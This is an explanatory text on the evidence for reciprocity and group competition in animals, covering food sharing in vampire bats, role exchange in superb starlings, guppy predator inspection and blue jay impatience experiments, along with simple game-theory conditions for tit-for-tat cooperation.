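Larger lion prides dominate smaller ones, so lions are a good species for studying the effects of competition between groups. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022) presents Heinsohn and Packer's experiment as an example of group selection in the wild. Heinsohn and Packer found the conflict of interest assumed in models of group competition, since laggards take fewer risks than leaders in the same pride. But they didn't measure whether prides with more leaders hold larger territories or raise more cubs, and the argument for group selection also depends on that.

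A comparison of two lion populations fits the prediction that animals help each other more when there is more conflict. In Tanzania's Ngorongoro Crater, where lions live at high density and compete intensely for territory, females seem more willing than those in the Serengeti to approach intruders when the odds are against them. But each lioness in the crater has a more valuable territory to lose, so she may take greater risks for her own sake.

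Experiments can vary the threat directly. *Experimental field evidence that out-group threats influence within-group behavior* reports one on seven groups of dwarf mongooses, small African carnivores that breed cooperatively. Researchers played them the calls of rival groups or presented them with the rivals' faeces. For the next hour, the mongooses foraged closer together than they did after the calls or faeces of harmless herbivores. Staying close may help a group defend itself, but it also protects the individual and is a much smaller sacrifice than feeding or fighting for someone else. So far, these studies show that animals respond to rival groups, but not that they evolved to help each other because groups compete.

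### Vampire bats: help received or kinship?

Vampire bats are the only bats that regurgitate food for others, according to the review *Reciprocity*. They live on blood and usually get either a large meal or none. A female who fails to feed may receive blood from others in her roost, who give up some of their own food to help her. Researchers can both observe and induce this sharing.

Wilkinson reported in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984) that food sharing among wild bats in Costa Rica depended equally on relatedness and on the opportunity for reciprocation. But most sharing was within families. Of 110 cases, 70 percent were mothers feeding their pups. Of the 21 other cases where the relationship was known, 16 were between close relatives and only one was between unrelated bats. All 21 were between bats that roosted together more than 60 percent of the time.

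To separate reciprocity from kinship, later experiments used captive bats that had all lived together for several years, so relatives were no more familiar with each other than non-relatives. The researchers deprived one bat of food for a night, returned it to the others and recorded which bats fed it and for how long. They observed 204 donations over two years and estimated relatedness from DNA.

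Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, then predicted how much each bat gave another from several factors at once:

| Factor | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Food the donor received from that bat | 0.32 |
| Sex of the donor | 0.26 |
| Grooming received | 0.20 |
| Relatedness | 0.07 |

The effect of relatedness was small enough to be due to chance. In the original report of the experiment, *Food sharing in vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson (2013) found that 64 percent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67 percent expected if bats ignored kinship. Related pairs did share a little more evenly than unrelated ones.

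These results show that unrelated bats can help each other. Kinship may still matter in the wild, where relatives may be the bats that spend the most time together. The results also do not show that a bat stops giving when its partner stops. The amount a bat gave was only weakly correlated (0.28) with the last donation it had received from the same partner, and giving and receiving were more clearly balanced over long periods.

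Carter (2015), in *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, tested what happens when a regular donor fails to help. He chose seven pairs of females that had shared food before, including four pairs of mothers and adult daughters. On three occasions over three weeks, he prevented each pair from sharing food by removing the donor or leaving it unfed. The relationships seemed unaffected afterwards. The bats were clearly not playing strict TFT, but they may have been making allowance for partners that were absent or had no food to give, as flycatchers do for neighbours that cannot join a mob.

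Three missed donations may also be too few to end a relationship. Suppose that a player keeps helping until its partner has failed to help n times, and then stops for good. A permanent defector receives b in each of the first n rounds, or b(1 − w<sup>n</sup>)/(1 − w) on average, while a cooperator earns (b − c)/(1 − w). Cooperating pays more if

w<sup>n</sup> > c/b.

For n = 1, this is the usual condition for TFT. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, a player can tolerate up to ten failures and still make permanent defection unprofitable. With w = 0.5, it can tolerate only one. So an animal with long-lasting relationships does not have to retaliate immediately for reciprocity to work, although a partner could exploit its patience by defecting only now and then.

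Having several partners also protects a bat against the loss of one. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2015) reports a related experiment in which females received less food when a past donor was unavailable. However, females that had fed more non-relatives in earlier years had more donors and received more food. Suppose each donor is absent or hungry one night in five, independently of the others. A bat with one donor then gets no help on 20 percent of the nights when it needs food, while a bat with three donors gets none on 0.8 percent. Feeding non-relatives can therefore benefit even a bat that has relatives in the roost.

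### How strangers start sharing

Observing bats that have shared food for years reveals little about how their relationship began. Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020), in *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, brought together females from two distant sites in Panama, 19 from one and eight from the other. They first introduced strangers in pairs or groups of four, then merged all the bats into one group, and observed them for 15 months.

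The bats usually groomed each other, which takes little effort, before they shared food. Among the wild-caught adult females, 78 percent of possible new pairs developed a grooming relationship, but only 16 percent began sharing food. Before a bat first received food from a stranger, it groomed that stranger more and more often, and the increase stopped once sharing began. Former strangers also tended to share in both directions. Thirteen pairs fed each other, compared with about five expected by chance.

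This pattern fits a strategy called raising the stakes, in which animals start with small favours and offer larger ones if the partner responds. Starting small makes it easier for cooperation to begin. If a TFT player in the running example gives only a tenth of the usual help in the first round, at a tenth of the cost, it loses 0.1 instead of 1 to an ALLD player, and the invasion barrier falls from 1/18 to 1/180.

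Bats with no familiar partner available formed new relationships much faster, with an average of 18 days from introduction to the first observed donation in the pairs and groups of four, compared with 232 days in the large group. A large group offers more chances to find a suitable partner, so similarity or attraction between particular bats is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Carter and colleagues still do not consider reciprocity proven. Proof would require preventing particular bats from returning help and showing that their partners then gave them less.

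*Forced proximity promotes the formation of enduring cooperative relationships in vampire bats* notes that animals may help those that happen to be nearby, or may move towards those that help them. Bats that had lived together in captivity for months kept associating for at least eight days after being released into the wild. So bats that often roost together may do so partly because they help each other, as well as helping each other because they are close by.

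### Starlings that exchange roles

Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups of 7 to 60 birds. Each breeding pair has up to 16 helpers, which feed the young and guard the nest. Biologists usually explain this cooperative breeding by kinship, because in many species the helpers raise their own younger siblings. They also tend to assume that helping can't be reciprocal, since birds normally help when young and then become permanent breeders.

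Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, found that starlings often switch between breeding and helping. Their study covered 40 breeding seasons over 20 years, with 563 helpers at 410 nests, so they could look for pairs in which one bird helped the other to breed and later received help in return. They found this in 142 of the 528 pairs where they could have observed it. On average, about nine months passed between helping and receiving help.

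The starlings gave more help to closer relatives, and an increase in relatedness from 0 to 0.19 went with 76 percent more help. But more than half of the help from birds living in the group where they were born went to non-relatives, and birds often helped non-relatives even when relatives were nesting at the same time. After controlling for kinship, Earl and colleagues found that birds gave 169 percent more help to those who had helped them at some time. The total help a bird received from its group did not explain this, so the starlings were not simply responding to help from one bird by helping any other.

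The overall result came mainly from birds that had joined from other groups. Females never bred in the group where they were born, so its other members could not repay them there. Among males that stayed in their birth group, reciprocity was hard to separate from kinship. An average for the species would therefore hide large differences between birds.

The 169 percent figure is good evidence of lasting mutual relationships, but weaker evidence that one bird's help causes the other's. Earl and colleagues recorded only whether a bird ever received help from a particular breeder, before or after giving it. Two birds that preferred each other for some other reason could produce the same result. Starlings also survive and breed better in larger groups, so helping may keep useful group members alive, as in lions. Experiments that make a bird seem more or less helpful could distinguish between these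 possibilities. A similar experiment on dwarf mongooses played recorded calls so that some individuals seemed to keep watch for the group more often, and others groomed them more later that day.

### Guppies that find similar partners

Guppy shoals constantly merge and split, so two fish in the same shoal may not meet again. When a predator appears, one or a few guppies may leave the shoal and approach it. This inspection is dangerous, but fish that stay behind can learn about the predator by watching the inspectors.

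Brask, Croft and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of non-kin cooperation*, tested whether wild guppies associate with others about as cooperative as themselves. The guppies did so in a population where cooperation was likely to matter a lot for survival, and relatedness did not explain it. Brask and colleagues did not find this pattern in a population where cooperation was likely to matter less.

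The result supports the idea from models of movement that cooperators can end up together without being relatives, but it doesn't show how. Cooperative fish might choose each other or prefer the same places, or fish that stay together might become more alike. Guppies also recognise individuals and prefer some shoalmates to others. According to *Fear of predation drives stable and differentiated social relationships in guppies*, fish with stronger social ties are more likely to cooperate during inspection. Sorting and reciprocity may therefore work together, since reciprocators need much less sorting than cooperators that meet only once.

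### Blue jays that wait for their food

Even when the same animals keep meeting, reciprocity may fail if they care too little about later rewards. If a player values food one round from now at only a fraction d of its present value, the condition for cooperating with a TFT partner changes from w > c/b to

wd > c/b.

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, d must be above 0.37. An animal that values food in the next round only a third as much as food now would do better, by its own valuation, to defect.

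David Stephens, Colleen McLinn and Jeffrey Stevens tested this with captive blue jays in 2002. The jays played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food against a partner that either followed TFT or always defected. In some treatments, the jays could eat after each round. In others, the food collected in a transparent container and they received it only after several rounds, so defecting no longer brought an earlier reward. Cooperation stayed high when the food accumulated and the partner played TFT, but declined in all other combinations.

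This is clear evidence that repetition alone may not be enough for animals to cooperate, but the artificial setting makes it hard to say how often impatience stops them in nature. Carter argues that such tests lack the social cues animals normally use with each other. If grooming is rewarding in itself, a bat that grooms a roost-mate may not have to weigh a future meal against a present one.

Differences between individuals also affect cooperation. In *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence*, Chia and Dubois (2017) paired zebra finches with a similar ability to hold back an action. Pairs with good self-control cooperated a lot and followed a forgiving version of TFT, while impulsive pairs cooperated less.

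### Is reciprocity rare, or are the definitions too narrow?

One review of animal societies, cited in *Game theory in biology*, concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity is rare and that mutual benefit, pseudo-reciprocity and coercion are more important. By contrast, *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* cites evidence of reciprocal exchange in over 160 species. This count is much broader because it includes animals that help anyone after receiving help, as well as those that return help to a particular partner.

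Carter argues that reciprocity seems rare mainly because researchers have defined it too narrowly. Some assume that it requires planning and accounting, yet plants and the fungi on their roots give more nutrients to partners that provide more in return. Others look only for immediate retaliation within a single pair, and would miss animals that switch partners or exchange different services. In one experiment with wild vervet monkeys, researchers let a low-ranking female open a food container for her group. The others immediately groomed her more relative to how much she groomed them. When a second female could also provide food, the first one's advantage fell by about half.

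A third requirement is that helping must reduce the helper's fitness at the time. Carter calls this a paradox, because reciprocity is supposed to benefit the helper. But one can measure what an animal would gain by refusing to help if its partner's later behaviour stayed the same. This would help to distinguish reciprocity from by-product benefit. The requirement is therefore reasonable, though hard to meet.

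The dispute looks less confusing if we separate the kinds of evidence:

| What researchers have to show | Examples |
|---|---|
| Particular pairs help each other, beyond what kinship explains | Vampire bats, superb starlings |
| An animal gives less to a partner that has helped less | Pied flycatchers, Norway rats |
| Refusing would pay if the partner did not respond | No clear case among the animals discussed here |

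In *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021) introduced each rat to four partners, some helpful and some not, on four consecutive days. On the fifth day the rat could provide food to one of them, and the help it gave closely matched the help it had received from that partner. Rats can therefore remember several partners separately, which weakens the argument that reciprocity is too demanding for animals.

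Carter is right that a failure to find strict TFT is weak evidence against reciprocity in long relationships. Reciprocity can also go undetected for lack of data. In the starling study, preferential help for relatives was evident after three breeding seasons, but reciprocity only after at least 27, so a ten-year study would have missed it. Even under a broad definition of reciprocity, though, a correlation between help given and help received does not show that animals withhold help from those who stop giving it. This response allows reciprocity to resist defectors in the models, but researchers have not yet demonstrated it in the bats or the starlings.
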